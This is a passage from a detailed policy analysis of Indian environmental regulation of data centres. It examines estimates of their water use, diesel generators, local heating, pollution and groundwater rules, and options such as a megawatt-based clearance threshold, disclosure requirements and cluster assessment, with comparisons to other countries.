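NatConnect proposed a lower figure of 37.5 billion litres a year, according to *AI and cloud firms are adopting water-efficient cooling amid rising usage concerns*. It seems to come from a rule of thumb. The standards body BSI cites an estimate that a 1-megawatt data centre with traditional evaporative cooling can use more than 25 million litres a year. At 25 million litres per megawatt, 1,500 megawatts would use exactly 37.5 billion. If NatConnect's figure was calculated this way, it assumes that every Indian data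 centre uses traditional evaporative cooling.

| Estimate for about 1.5 gigawatts | Billion litres a year | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mordor Intelligence, repeated by TERI | 150 | 11.4 |
| NatConnect | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| All heat removed by evaporation | 20 | 1.5 |
| International Energy Agency's typical site, scaled up | 11 | 0.8 |
| Operators' reports, scaled up | 2.7 to 11.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

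The rates in the last column are calculated as if the data centres ran at full capacity all year. They don't, so the true rates would be somewhat higher for a given amount of water.

On this evidence, India's data centres probably use between 3 and 20 billion litres of water a year on site. For 2030, removing all the heat from TERI's 45 terawatt-hours by evaporation would take about 68 billion litres, plus the water drained from the cooling towers. Actual use should be well below that if dry cooling spreads.

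A large data centre could strain a nearby town's water supply even if the national total is lower. Shalu Agrawal of CEEW told Mongabay India that data centres account for only 0.02–0.03% of India's water demand, but that they could put worrying pressure on particular places. The percentage seems to be based on the 150 billion litres, so it is probably too high. The Mongabay India article also cites a map by WRI India, a research organisation, which shows more than half of the country's data centres in water-stressed regions.

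A water balance for each site shows whether a developer's own inflows and outflows match, but not whether the river or aquifer can support the project along with everyone else who uses it. Anshuman, TERI's director of water resources, argued in October that officials should assess data centres in water-stressed regions against the capacity of the river basin as well as each project's needs, according to Hindustan Times' *Water proximity must guide data centre projects* (2026).

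TERI's advice on cooling is sounder than its water projection. TERI recommends assessing water and electricity together. A committee that pressed a developer only to cut water use might approve a site that needs considerably more power.

### Diesel generators

Scientists for People also objected that the management plans reported "no major point source emissions". A point source is a single identifiable outlet, such as a chimney, and Peddavedu would have 110 generators with exhausts. Together the generators could produce about 308 megawatts at a typical power factor, enough to run the entire site. The group is right that the description is wrong when the generators are running.

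Their pollution would depend mainly on how often that happens. The United States allows large emergency diesel engines without extra exhaust treatment to emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburnt hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, all 110 generators at full power would release about 2 tonnes an hour. Twenty hours a year would produce only about 40 tonnes, but a long power cut could badly affect the air nearby for a day. The group said nobody had modelled the generators running at the same time in an emergency. Its submission, as Counterview describes it, contains no emissions measurements or modelling either.

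State authorities sometimes review generators. In 2020 Uttar Pradesh's authority let the operator Yotta replace gas generators with diesel ones at its data centre park in Greater Noida, near Delhi. The park has 30 generators of 2.25 megawatts each. The authority required low-sulphur fuel and compliance with national air and noise standards, according to Down To Earth. Low-sulphur diesel reduces soot but does not directly cut carbon dioxide emissions.

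The Telangana group also said that the plans did not consider battery fires, which can release toxic smoke and contaminate the water used to fight them. It added that the developers had not disclosed whether their cooling fluids would contain PFAS, chemicals that persist for a very long time in soil and groundwater. A committee could reasonably ask about both risks, though the group did not show that the sites would use PFAS.

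### Local heating

Data centres warm the air around them, but evidence on how much is still limited. Pulipaka (2026), in *Data Centres Will Add To Summer Heat, Public Hearing Must*, reported findings that air up to 500 metres downwind of operating data centres was 0.7–0.9°C warmer on average, with a peak of 2.2°C. The sites drew 36 to 169 megawatts.

Measuring downwind is a sensible design if researchers also measure upwind at the same time, because both measurements are then taken in the same weather. This separates the data centre's heat from the city's general warmth better than comparing the site with distant countryside would. The size of the effect is also physically plausible. A stream of air 500 metres wide and 50 metres deep, moving at 3 metres a second, would warm by about 1.9°C if it absorbed 169 megawatts of heat.

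Applying these temperatures directly to the Indian projects would be risky. Peddavedu would draw 278 megawatts, and each of the first two Visakhapatnam parks would average about 813, nearly five times the largest site in the reported range. Bigger sites usually spread their heat over more land, so the warming would not rise in proportion to their power. But if the two Visakhapatnam parks ran at full power, their heat would average about 900 watts per square metre of their allotted land, roughly four times the average sunshine there over day and night.

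The heat would also continue after dark, when the air is usually stiller and disperses it less. Scientists for People said that the Telangana plans did not assess heat islands, plumes of waste heat or effects on night-time cooling. The effects of several sites close together could add up. Hyderabad already has more than 30 data centres and plans for another of 1 gigawatt, according to The Pioneer's *Hyderabad's 1-GW data centre raises concerns over power and water use* (2026).

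The missing information about cooling also matters for heat. An evaporative system carries most of the heat away as water vapour, so the air nearby becomes more humid but warms less. A dry system releases nearly all of it as hot air. If the developer at Peddavedu does plan to use almost no cooling water, the people living closest to the site will get more of the heat, and the committee had good reason to ask where it would go.

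## Do other laws fill the gap?

Other laws cover most of the pollution from a data centre but do much less about its water use. Singh's August reply named five things that apply alongside environmental clearance. Three are binding: the Water Act, the Air Act and the groundwater guidelines. The other two, the District Cooling Guidelines and the AI summit's working group, place no duty on anyone.

| | Trigger | Binding? | Applies before the site is fixed? | Limits the quantity of water? | Public say | Penalty |
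|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water Act 1974 | Likely discharge of sewage or effluent | Yes | Before construction, but usually after the developer has the land | Not directly | No hearing, but a register of consents | Prison and a fine for having no consent; closure |
| Air Act 1981 | Air pollution from an industrial plant | Yes | As for the Water Act | No | No hearing | Financial penalties; closure |
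| Groundwater guidelines 2020 | Taking groundwater | Yes | Only by closing some areas to new industrial wells | Yes, for groundwater only | No hearing, but water audits go online | Payment per cubic metre; sealed wells |
| District Cooling Guidelines 2023 | None | No | No | No | None | None |
| AI summit working group | None | No | No | No | None | None |

### Pollution board consents

Under the Water Act, a developer needs the state pollution control board's consent before building anything likely to discharge sewage or industrial wastewater. The operator needs a second consent before starting up. This covers almost every data centre, because even a dry-cooled one produces sewage from its toilets, and one with cooling towers must regularly drain salty water from the towers. If the board does not decide within four months, the Act treats the consent as granted.

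On paper, the penalties for operating without consent are serious. An offender can face up to six years in prison and a fine, and the board can close a site or cut off its electricity and water. By contrast, building without environmental clearance has carried only a financial penalty under the Environment (Protection) Act since 2024.

The lawyer Yashasvi Rathore told BOOM that consents cover whether a site meets discharge and emission standards, but not whether it should exist at that location and scale. This is largely right. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower is not a discharge, so if a tower evaporates four-fifths of its water, the board's effluent standards apply only to the remaining fifth.

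The boards have some control over water consumption. They can demand information from anyone who takes a substantial amount of water from a stream or well. They also often include a daily water figure in a consent, though that figure normally starts as the applicant's own estimate.

According to ThePrint, the ministry told Parliament that the boards enforce prescribed standards for "water use" and wastewater. Water-use standards exist for some industries, including coal power, but apparently not for data centres. The central government could set one under the 1986 Act without amending the EIA Notification. Until 2017 it charged certain industries a levy on the water they consumed, but Parliament repealed the levy when it introduced the goods and services tax.

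The Air Act covers noise and solid, liquid and gaseous substances that pollute the air, but not water use. At a data centre, it applies mainly to generators.

The Air Act probably does not cover the hot air from a dry cooler, because heat is not a substance. The Water Act does cover hot wastewater, because its definition of pollution includes changes to the physical properties of water. A dry-cooled data centre could therefore warm its neighbourhood without breaching either Act.

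### How boards classify data centres

Pollution boards sort industries into colour categories, from Red for the most polluting to White for the least. Red industries get the closest scrutiny, and White ones need only inform the board. A fifth category, Blue, covers essential environmental services such as waste treatment. The Central Pollution Control Board issued its latest directions on these categories in February 2025, and the Maharashtra Pollution Control Board (MPCB) followed with a circular that June, according to MPCB's *Revised Categorisation of Industries (R/O/G/W/B)*.

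It is unclear whether any board has a specific category for data centres. A board can classify a data centre by its building, as Himachal Pradesh's rule for smaller building projects would allow, or by its generators. The central board's 2016 list put diesel generators above 5 megavolt-amperes in the Red category and those between 1 and 5 in Orange. Each generator planned at Peddavedu in Telangana would be Orange, but together they total 385 megavolt-amperes, so a board that added them up would treat the site as Red.

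The category makes little difference if nobody inspects the site. Rathore said in the interview that state boards lack the capacity to monitor large, complex data centres, but gave no figures. About half the posts at the boards were vacant in 2024.

### The groundwater guidelines

The groundwater guidelines are the only measure in the reply that directly controls how much water a site takes. Ministers rely on them heavily, and Construction World reported that the water ministry also cited them in its answer in the spring. They are legally binding because the government issued them under the Environment (Protection) Act.

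The Central Ground Water Authority's *Consolidated MoJS Guidelines to Regulate and Control Ground Water Extraction in India* (2023) require industries and infrastructure projects to have a no-objection certificate to take groundwater. A few are exempt, such as sites that draw up to 5 kilolitres a day for drinking and domestic use only. Certificate holders must install tamper-proof meters that report remotely, and must renew the certificate every few years.

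The central authority handles industrial and commercial applications in 19 states and territories, according to *groundwater govts actions to recharge regulate in 2025 in india* (2026) by SANDRP, a network that campaigns on rivers and dams. State bodies handle them elsewhere. The guidelines apply nationwide and override conflicting state rules, though states can set stricter ones.

How much protection the groundwater guidelines give depends on whether a data centre counts as an industry or as infrastructure, and they do not list data centres as either. In an "over-exploited" area, the worst of four grades of groundwater stress, a new industry cannot get a certificate for process water unless it is a micro, small or medium enterprise, but a new infrastructure project can, because the guidelines treat such projects as tied to their location.

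A developer could make a good case that a data centre counts as infrastructure. The finance ministry put data centres of at least 5 megawatts on its infrastructure list in 2022, although that list is about access to finance. The groundwater guidelines' examples of infrastructure include special economic zones and warehouses. But they include commercial infrastructure that needs water for "drinking /domestic use", which does not cover cooling. The reason for the exception also fits data centres poorly, because they can often be built somewhere with more water, whereas a metro station has to be where the passengers are.

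Being classed as an industry brings other duties. An industry that takes more than 100 kilolitres of groundwater a day must have a water audit every two years and cut its groundwater use by at least 20% over three years. If it takes that much in an area with any grade of groundwater stress, it must also commission an impact assessment that includes a model of the groundwater within 5 kilometres. For a data centre that needs no EIA report, this could be the only detailed study of its effect on local water. Infrastructure projects need a similar study only if they pump water out of the ground during construction.

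This permission usually comes too late to influence the choice of site. A new industry has to attach proof that the project exists, such as its consent to establish or environmental clearance, and an infrastructure project can use its approved building plan.

Groundwater charges are too low to change how a data centre cools its servers. The highest rate for industry and infrastructure is 20 rupees per kilolitre. Rystad estimates that dry cooling saves 2.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, which would save an operator about 0.04 rupees at that rate. The extra electricity, at least 0.30 kilowatt-hours on Rystad's figures, would cost about 2 rupees if power costs 7 rupees per kilowatt-hour. Even if dry cooling needed only a third of that extra electricity, the electricity would cost about sixteen times the saving in groundwater charges.

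Taking groundwater without a certificate costs more. An industry that illegally drew 1,000 kilolitres a day in an over-exploited area for a year would owe:

1,000 kilolitres × 160 rupees × 365 days = 58.4 million rupees

That is ten times the charge for taking the same amount legally. Officials can also seal the well and disconnect its power, which would probably worry an operator more. The penalties for breaking a certificate's conditions are much smaller, from 50,000 to 1 million rupees. The penalty for a missing or faulty meter is 200,000 rupees.

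The groundwater guidelines do not cover water from a river or a city main, so they would largely not apply to the main supply at Visakhapatnam, where the state plans to provide data centres with water from the Polavaram dam project.

### The cooling guidelines and the working group

According to NDTV, the District Cooling Guidelines advise operators to use treated water but do not require it, so a data centre could use drinking water for cooling without breaking them.

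Following this advice could still help a water-stressed city, because a cooling tower that uses treated sewage leaves more fresh water for other users. For another industry, the government has already gone beyond advice. Its 2016 electricity tariff policy requires thermal power stations within 50 kilometres of a municipal sewage treatment plant to use the treated water.

The working group affects individual projects even less. It was part of the AI summit held in Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, almost six months before Singh's reply. Such a group could recommend a binding rule, but it cannot refuse a permit or fine anyone.

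### Rules the reply left out

The published accounts of the reply do not mention several binding laws, probably because Sudha Murty's questions were mainly about water. Whether the strongest of these laws apply depends on where a project is.

Developers need separate approval from the central government to build on forest land, whatever the size of the building. The state must also settle the rights of people who live in or depend on the forest before it hands over the land. Building inside a wildlife sanctuary needs permission under the Wildlife (Protection) Act. Outside a sanctuary, the national wildlife board mainly reviews projects that also need environmental clearance, so it would usually not review a building under 20,000 square metres. Local rules for an eco-sensitive zone may still restrict construction.

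The 2019 coastal zone rules generally cover land within 500 metres of the high tide line, narrower strips beside tidal creeks, and pipes that cross the shore. A data centre several kilometres inland would therefore need coastal clearance if it built its own seawater intake and outfall. This would matter at Visakhapatnam if any of the developers chose seawater cooling.

Other rules apply to equipment and waste wherever the site is. Diesel generators up to 800 kilowatts have had to meet tighter emission standards since July 2023. Larger engines, including those planned at Peddavedu, come under separate limits dating from 2002. Both sets of limits apply to each engine's exhaust emissions, so they do not restrict how many engines a developer can put on one site.

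States that have adopted energy codes for commercial buildings apply them to buildings with a connected load of 100 kilowatts or more. The codes set standards for insulation, cooling, lighting and electrical systems, but do not cap the electricity that servers use. Large consumers that buy power directly from a generating company must also get a rising share of it from renewable sources, reaching about 43% in 2029–30. Rathore therefore went too far in telling BOOM that there were no binding rules on efficiency or renewable power. The IT ministry's 2023 guidelines on green data centres are only advisory, as Rathore said.

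Under the e-waste rules of 2022, an organisation that uses at least 1,000 listed electronic items in a year must pass its discarded equipment to registered recyclers, refurbishers or producers. Any large data centre would meet that threshold. Similar rules cover batteries.

### A data centre of 19,000 square metres

Suppose a company builds a 19,000-square-metre data centre on a small plot in a water-stressed city. The plot is away from forests, sanctuaries and the coast, and all the cooling water comes from the municipal supply.

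At the power density of the first two Visakhapatnam parks, it would draw about 104 megawatts. If evaporation removed all the heat at full power, it would need roughly 3,700 kilolitres of water a day, enough for nearly 28,000 people at the government norm of 135 litres each, which BOOM cites.

The building is too small to need environmental clearance. The company would need:

- consent to establish and consent to operate from the state pollution control board, under the Water and Air Acts;
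- the board's authorisation for hazardous waste, such as used generator oil;
- building permission from the city, which is also where any energy code and rainwater harvesting rules would apply;
- water and sewer connections from the city's utility;
- a licence to store diesel in bulk, which is mainly about fire safety;
- permission to cut down any trees on the plot, in most states;
- a groundwater certificate, but only if the builders use well water or have to pump water out of the foundations.

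The groundwater certificate could be the most demanding of these. If the foundations went below the water table, the company would have to commission an impact report and a model of the groundwater within 5 kilometres. In an over-exploited area, it could use well water for construction only if there was no treated sewage within 10 kilometres. The law might therefore require a study of a few months' pumping during construction without requiring one of the water the site would use for decades afterwards.

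The city's utility would decide whether to supply the 3,700 kilolitres. It could refuse, charge more or offer treated sewage instead, and a well-run utility would consider the request carefully. But none of the national rules mentioned in the reply would require it to assess the effect on other users, consult residents or publish its reasons.

The groundwater guidelines also push companies towards the city supply, because an industry can get a certificate only if the local utility can't provide enough water. If the utility pumps its water from wells, the data centre would use groundwater indirectly, but the utility would hold the certificate and pay 0.50 rupees per kilolitre. A new industry barred from sinking a well for cooling water in an over-exploited area could therefore still buy water from the same aquifer through the utility.

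### How strong is the government's case?

The government's best argument is that India's laws regulate what a project does to its surroundings, so they don't need to name data centres. Separate rules cover polluted water, generator exhaust, wells, forest land and old batteries. Unlike environmental clearance, most of these rules apply to small data centres as well as large ones.

Consents also last longer than the one-off review of a building. An operator who switches to AI servers may not need a new review under item 8. But if the extra heat requires more cooling towers, the operator needs fresh consent from the pollution board for any new or altered discharge.

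The constitution gives the central government another good argument, because it makes water supply mainly a state responsibility. A city utility should know its reservoirs and pipes better than officials in Delhi do. The central government can reasonably say that deciding which customers a city supplies isn't its job.

This case is convincing on pollution, provided the boards have enough staff to enforce the law, and fairly convincing on wells. It is weak on how much river or municipal water a data centre uses, which was the main subject of Murty's questions. The laws in the reply also do not cover waste heat in the air or the combined demand of several data centres in one area. A utility or state water department may consider total demand, but these laws do not require it to before a developer commits to a site.

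Residents have some legal protection once a site is running. They can inspect the pollution board's register of consents and take breaches of the Water and Air Acts to the National Green Tribunal. But a data centre can use a large share of a city's water without breaching either Act, and residents would then have to rely on the utility or their elected representatives.

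## Should data centres have their own clearance rule?

The main arguments for keeping the present rules are that India wants data centres built quickly, and that their effects depend more on design and location than on their legal category. Ministers have made both points in public, but they have not given either as the reason for leaving data centres off the schedule in the published replies to Parliament.

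### The case for the present rules

India's data centre capacity roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *India's data centre capacity jumps 4-fold since 2020 to 1,500 MW* (2026). The government wants much more, and its 2026–27 budget gave eligible foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use data centres in India. Sharma (2026), in *The New York lesson*, cites government figures of $70 billion in committed investment and another $90 billion in the pipeline. Investors put in only $13–15 billion between 2020 and 2024, according to research cited by Business Standard.

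Fifteen states have their own policies for attracting data centres. The Secretariat's *Cloud Ambitions, Ground Realities* describes exemptions from electricity duty, cheap land and single-window clearance, in which one office handles all of a developer's applications. A state that reviewed projects more carefully than its neighbours might lose them. That risk is an argument for a national rule, which would apply to every state equally. Shalu Agrawal of CEEW told Mongabay India that a clear national framework would discourage developers from shopping around for the best incentives.

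Delay is a more serious concern. Differences between state procedures already hold up projects, according to EY's *India's data centers need policy coherence as much as capacity*. A full EIA would take longer than the present review. It usually starts with about three months of field measurements, and the hearing and appraisal can take another three and a half months. The first two Visakhapatnam parks got their clearances in nine days. Some of the extra work could overlap with other planning, though. Google announced its hub six months before the developer applied for clearance, which would have been long enough to take the measurements.

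### What the government has and hasn't argued

When asked about environmental effects, ministers have mostly said that existing laws cover them. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, also told the Rajya Sabha in March that water use varies with the cooling technology. An unnamed official said in September that modern systems need almost no water.

In an open letter to the environment minister, *Ministry of Environment and Forests must get every project of AI/Data Centre*, Sarma accuses state governments of ignoring environmental concerns to attract companies, and the ministry of joining the "cheer leaders". The government has made investment a priority, but Sarma gives no direct evidence that this is why the ministry has left data centres off the schedule. The closest official statement to that effect is in a 2020 draft policy, which listed "complex clearance processes" among the obstacles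 to the industry's growth.

Data centre designs do vary, but so do those of power stations, and the schedule still lists power stations by megawatts. Listing a project requires officials to find out what it will do before construction starts, and doesn't imply that it is harmful. This check is more useful when designs vary than when they are all alike.

Another argument against a special rule is that data centres use a small share of India's electricity. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government think tank NITI Aayog, said in October that they use about 0.5% and might use up to 2% within a decade, according to Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026).

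That forecast may be too low. In July the power ministry projected 26.3 gigawatts of additional load from AI data centres by 2031–32, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). This would be about 7% of the national peak demand forecast for 2032. Ministers gave lower figures for the same year in March (13.56 gigawatts) and August (about 17). The three projections may use different definitions, but they vary too widely to give much confidence that the industry will stay small.

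### The draft national policy

India has been working on a national data centre policy since 2020 and still doesn't have one. The IT ministry (MeitY) opened the first draft, *Data Centre Policy 2020* (2020), to public comment that November. The draft was mainly a plan to attract investment. It proposed single-window clearance, a published list of approvals with time limits, and ready-made parks with "pre-approved clearances". It set no limit on water use and treated water as something for the parks to supply.

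The draft also said that data centre buildings need different norms from offices and other commercial buildings, and called for a separate category in the National Building Code. The ministry was concerned with construction and safety rather than the environment, but the draft is still an awkward precedent for a government that now clears data centres under the same entry as offices.

A later reply in the Parliament Digital Library described the policy as "being finalised", but the government never adopted it. The government did act on one of the main proposals in 2022, when it gave larger data centres infrastructure status.

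The IT ministry then started again with a 2025 draft and consulted the industry on it on 5 August that year, according to NeGD, the government's e-governance division. Aryan reported in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years* that the proposed tax exemption would depend on targets for new capacity, jobs and power usage effectiveness. This draft does not seem to have become policy either, since Sharma wrote in July 2026 that India still had no national policy.

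A tax break tied to power usage effectiveness alone would reward developers for choosing evaporative cooling, which saves electricity but uses more water. The government could avoid this by adding a target for water usage effectiveness, for which India already has a published standard.

### Advice to the states

On 14 October 2026 NITI Aayog published a framework to help states evaluate data centre proposals. States should check whether electricity, water, land and supporting infrastructure are available before approving a project, according to Hindustan Times' *States asked to assess resources before clearing data centres* (2026). Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water* (2026) reported that the checks include long-term water assessments and the grid upgrades that large sites would need.

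Critics say nobody asked many of these questions at Visakhapatnam. But the framework is voluntary, so a state eager for a project could ignore it. According to Webindia123's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework* (2026), it is meant to support decisions rather than add regulation, and states can adapt it to their own priorities.

NITI Aayog's statement, reported in Prokerala's *NITI Aayog unveils data‑centre evaluation framework to guide states on sustainable growth* (2026), lists as contributors industry, the IT and power ministries, and the government department that promotes industry. It does not mention the environment or water ministries.

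Some parts of the framework could be useful even if the EIA Notification doesn't change. The framework recommends linking state incentives to measurable results and monitoring whether developers keep their commitments. It also calls for a decommissioning plan, according to Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026). A state could write all of these into its contract with a developer without waiting for the central government to act.

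### The change to mining clearances

The environment ministry's latest amendment to the schedule suggests that it would be reluctant to take on clearing data centres itself. On 18 November 2026 the ministry raised the limit for state clearance of non-coal mines from 250 to 500 hectares, Choubey reported. It said that state authorities had two decades of experience, had expertise comparable to the central committees', and already handled coal mines of up to 500 hectares.

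The ministry would find it hard to say this about mines and then argue that data centres need central appraisal. But the amendment changed only who decides, and the mines still need clearance. The ministry could add data centres to the schedule as a Category B project and leave the decision with the states.

The ministry published the draft amendment on 27 July and the final text less than four months later. At that pace, a new entry for data centres could be in force by the spring of 2027 if the ministry wanted one.

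### A new entry in the schedule

Activists and lawyers told Mongabay India that data centres should have their own category for environmental clearance. Donthi Narasimha Reddy, an environmental policy expert, wants the ministry to make impact assessments mandatory for data centres, according to Pulipaka. Any workable rule would need a minimum size, but neither account gives one. The 2020 draft policy defined a data centre as a "dedicated secure space within a building" for computing equipment, which would cover a bank's server room.

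Megawatts are the obvious unit for a limit, because the industry already uses them and officials could check a developer's figure against the electricity connection it has requested. A megawatt limit would also cover upgrades, since an operator that switched to AI servers could need clearance even if the building stayed the same size.

If data centres had their own entry, the exemption from public consultation for building and township projects would not automatically cover them, so a data centre placed in Category B1 would normally need both an EIA report and a hearing. The ministry could also publish standard terms of reference for data centres, covering cooling, water use on the hottest day, waste heat and generators. The General Condition would apply only if the ministry listed it beside the new entry.

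The main objection is that megawatts are a poor measure of local harm. A 60-megawatt site with dry coolers on an industrial estate might trouble its neighbours less than a 30-megawatt site with evaporative towers in a town short of water. Developers could also divide a campus into phases, each just below the megawatt limit, as they can now with floor area.

Both problems can be addressed. State expert committees could screen the projects and put the simpler ones in Category B2, and the entry could count phases on the same site together. The extra work should be manageable. Tripathi and colleagues counted about 271 data centres in India in January 2026. Their total capacity is around 1,500 megawatts, an average of between 5 and 6 megawatts each, so a 50-megawatt threshold would exclude most existing sites.

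### Reclassification as industry or infrastructure

Scientists for People, the group that criticised the Telangana clearances, objected to treating data centres as ordinary buildings. Some activists quoted by Mongabay India want the law to class data centres as infrastructure projects with very large resource needs. That label would be more accurate, but its practical effect would depend on which law used it.

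Labelling data centres has no effect under the EIA Notification unless they also have an entry and a threshold. The existing entry for industrial estates would cover only data centre parks far larger than those at Visakhapatnam.

Classing data centres as infrastructure could weaken the groundwater guidelines by letting them use wells in over-exploited areas that are closed to large new industries. Campaigners who want to protect groundwater therefore have reason to ask for data centres to be classed as an industry. NITI Aayog's recommendation that states treat them as "strategic infrastructure" has no legal force, but it could lead officials to class them as infrastructure instead.

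### Public hearings

Environmentalists told Pulipaka that public hearings should take place before anyone sets up a data centre. To require hearings, the ministry would need to remove the exemption for data centres or create a separate entry for them.

A hearing can bring out facts that the developer's papers omit. With a hearing at Visakhapatnam, the developer would have had to answer objections about the reservoir below the third park before the authority decided.

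Hearings take time, and they wouldn't always reach the people most affected. If a data centre takes water from a river 100 kilometres away, the farmers who depend on that river may never hear about a meeting at the site. They can comment in writing as part of the public consultation, but only if they know about the project. Residents also don't get a veto, since the committee can recommend clearance after hearing their objections. A hearing without an EIA report would be much less useful, because people would have little to examine beyond the developer's summary.

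### Disclosure of cooling, water and energy

The easiest reform would be to make developers disclose how they will cool their servers and how much water and electricity the cooling will use. State expert committees could ask for this now, without any amendment. A national rule would make the answers consistent and could require operators to report actual use every year.

There is a clear gap in official information on the environmental effects of data centres. Indumugi C., a legal counsel at the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Mongabay India that the group had made a freedom of information request on the subject. The telecoms regulator passed it to the IT ministry, which replied that it had no information. The proposal also has some support from business, since EY recommends common sustainability reporting as part of a national framework.

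Agrawal wants to go further and set national benchmarks for power and water usage effectiveness that tighten every few years. She suggested making them a condition of the incentives that data centres already receive, and pointed to Singapore, which rewards energy efficiency. This could work well in India because the tax holiday is so generous. The government could decline to subsidise sites that perform badly without having to refuse anyone permission to build.

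The right level is harder to settle. Sharma cites UN Environment Programme benchmarks: a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 to 1.2, water use falling towards 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and 80% renewable power. Meeting the first two together would be difficult in India, where, according to Sify, data centres are only now approaching a power usage effectiveness of 1.3.

Companies may object that the figures are commercially sensitive. Lais Martins, a journalist who covers data centres in Brazil, told Mongabay India that confidentiality claims keep many documents there from the public. A competitor would probably learn little from the type of cooling or the daily water requirement, though detailed hourly electricity data might reveal more. A better objection is that disclosure sets no limits, so an operator could accurately report very high water use and continue it.

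### Assessing clusters together

Scientists for People complained that nobody had studied the combined effect of the Telangana data centres, and speakers at a meeting in Visakhapatnam called for an independent review of all the sites planned nearby. Sarma's letter asks the ministry to have every data centre project in the country examined "in a comprehensive manner".

A state could choose a zone, assess how much water and power it could supply and how much heat it could absorb, and only then allot land. Each new project would use up part of that capacity. NITI Aayog has already recommended that states identify suitable zones. Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow there, said the aim was to prepare for demand instead of facing shortages after approving projects.

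It would be difficult to do fairly. Companies announce projects at different times, and the first to arrive can't know what will follow. If the zone reached its limit early, a company with an efficient design might be turned away while a wasteful one kept operating. The state would also be limiting an industry it was trying to attract, which would give it a reason to be optimistic about the water supply. An independent body could do the assessment, but the state would still control most of the data.

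Even so, this is the only proposal that addresses the total demand on a river or a city. A committee that examines applications one at a time could approve ten projects that are each reasonable but together need more water than the area has.

### Maharashtra's policy and committee

Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, has gone further than the central government in acknowledging the problem. It adopted a Green Data Centre Policy in 2026. On 25 June its industries minister, Uday Samant, announced a committee to study the effects of data centres on water, power, the environment, global warming and local livelihoods, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres* (2026). Samant said the state would ask the nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar to chair it.

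The state plans to finalise guidelines on regulation, environmental norms, electronic waste and water after the committee reports. The announcement gave no deadline, and it is unclear whether the committee has reported yet. The committee's planned members include experts and officials from development agencies, municipal corporations and the industries department. Prokerala does not mention the state pollution control board, which would have to enforce many of the new rules.

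Samant also promised that data centres would use only treated sewage, not drinking water. Amazon is spending about 5 billion rupees on treatment and supply, and the investment firm Blackstone about 20 billion. This is more concrete than the central government's advice to use treated water "wherever feasible".

However, Samant said that projects in three areas needed 300 million litres of water, presumably per day. That is enough to cool about 8,300 megawatts of data centres by evaporation alone, more than five times India's present capacity. Maharashtra's planners evidently don't expect the "near zero" water demand that the central government's official described in September.

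The state hopes to reach 30 to 40 gigawatts. If all of that used evaporative cooling, it would need 1.1 to 1.4 billion litres of water a day. Samant's promise may hold for the first projects, but to keep it at that scale, the state would have to treat and deliver far more sewage or require dry cooling.

### How other countries decide

Few countries seem to list data centres by name in their environmental assessment laws. Most cover them through some other feature, such as land, power or fuel.

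| Place | What brings a data centre in | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| England | Usually a site above 0.5 or 1 hectare | Screening, then a full assessment if significant effects are likely |
| European Union | At least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Annual reporting of energy and water use |
| United States, federal | A federal permit, funding or land | Environmental review by the federal agency |
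| New York State | 50 megawatts or more | A pause on new permits for up to a year |
| Ireland | A new grid connection | Conditions or restrictions on connecting |
| Chile | Enough stored diesel | Entry into the environmental assessment system |

England bases its thresholds on land area, as item 8(b) does, but they are at least fifty times lower. They apply to industrial estates and urban development, the categories planners usually use for data centres. If a project exceeds a threshold, the planning authority only has to consider whether it needs a full assessment. In *Data Centres*, a ministerial answer to the UK Parliament, Narayan (2026) states that planning rules require assessment of energy use, water consumption and land use. Larger data centres can now apply through the national route for major infrastructure, which has the same requirements.

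The European Union lets member states decide which industrial and urban developments need an impact assessment. Its energy efficiency law explicitly covers data centres, with a threshold of 500 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power demand of one of the first two Visakhapatnam parks. The law only requires data centres to report, so it is a model for disclosure rather than clearance.

New York and the US federal government have used megawatt thresholds for opposite purposes. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York paused environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. According to Sharma, her main reasons were electricity bills and grid capacity. A federal executive order of July 2025 told agencies to speed up permits for data centre projects, which it defined as those needing more than 100 megawatts of new load. A government that sets a threshold therefore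 still has to decide whether to review the largest projects more closely or approve them faster.

Ireland has regulated data centres through the electricity grid. It restricted new connections in key regions in 2021 and published a plan for large energy users in January 2026, according to Deccan Herald's *Data centres test India's energy discipline*. This approach controls electricity demand well because large data centres depend on the grid operator. It does little about water, which is a smaller problem in Ireland than in Visakhapatnam.

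Chile shows the weakness of an indirect trigger. Its rules cover the storage of flammable substances, so data centres came under environmental review because of the diesel for their generators. The government later raised the storage limit, which exempted many of them from review even though their water and electricity use had not changed.

### What each trigger would catch

The table below uses example sites to compare the present floor area limit of 20,000 square metres with three possible alternatives: 50 megawatts of power, 1,000 kilolitres of fresh water a day, and 100 kilolitres of stored diesel. The water and diesel limits are only illustrations. Where a site's diesel storage is unknown, it is estimated at the same amount per megawatt as at the first two Visakhapatnam parks.

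| Data centre | Floor area | Power | Declared fresh water | Stored diesel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarluvada or Rambilli, about 813 MW each | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Peddavedu in Telangana, 278 MW | Caught | Caught | Missed | Probably caught |
| 19,000 sq m, 104 MW, evaporative cooling | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The same building with dry cooling | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
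| 7,300 sq m, 40 MW, evaporative cooling | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| 25,000 sq m, 25 MW, dry cooling | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The water trigger performs worst on the real projects, because the first two Visakhapatnam parks and Peddavedu all declared far less than 1,000 kilolitres a day and would not meet it. If those figures are right, the sites don't need a review of their water use, though they might still need one for heat and generators. If the figures leave out cooling, the trigger would miss the projects where it was most needed. A developer could avoid clearance by declaring too little water use, and nobody would check the figure before construction.

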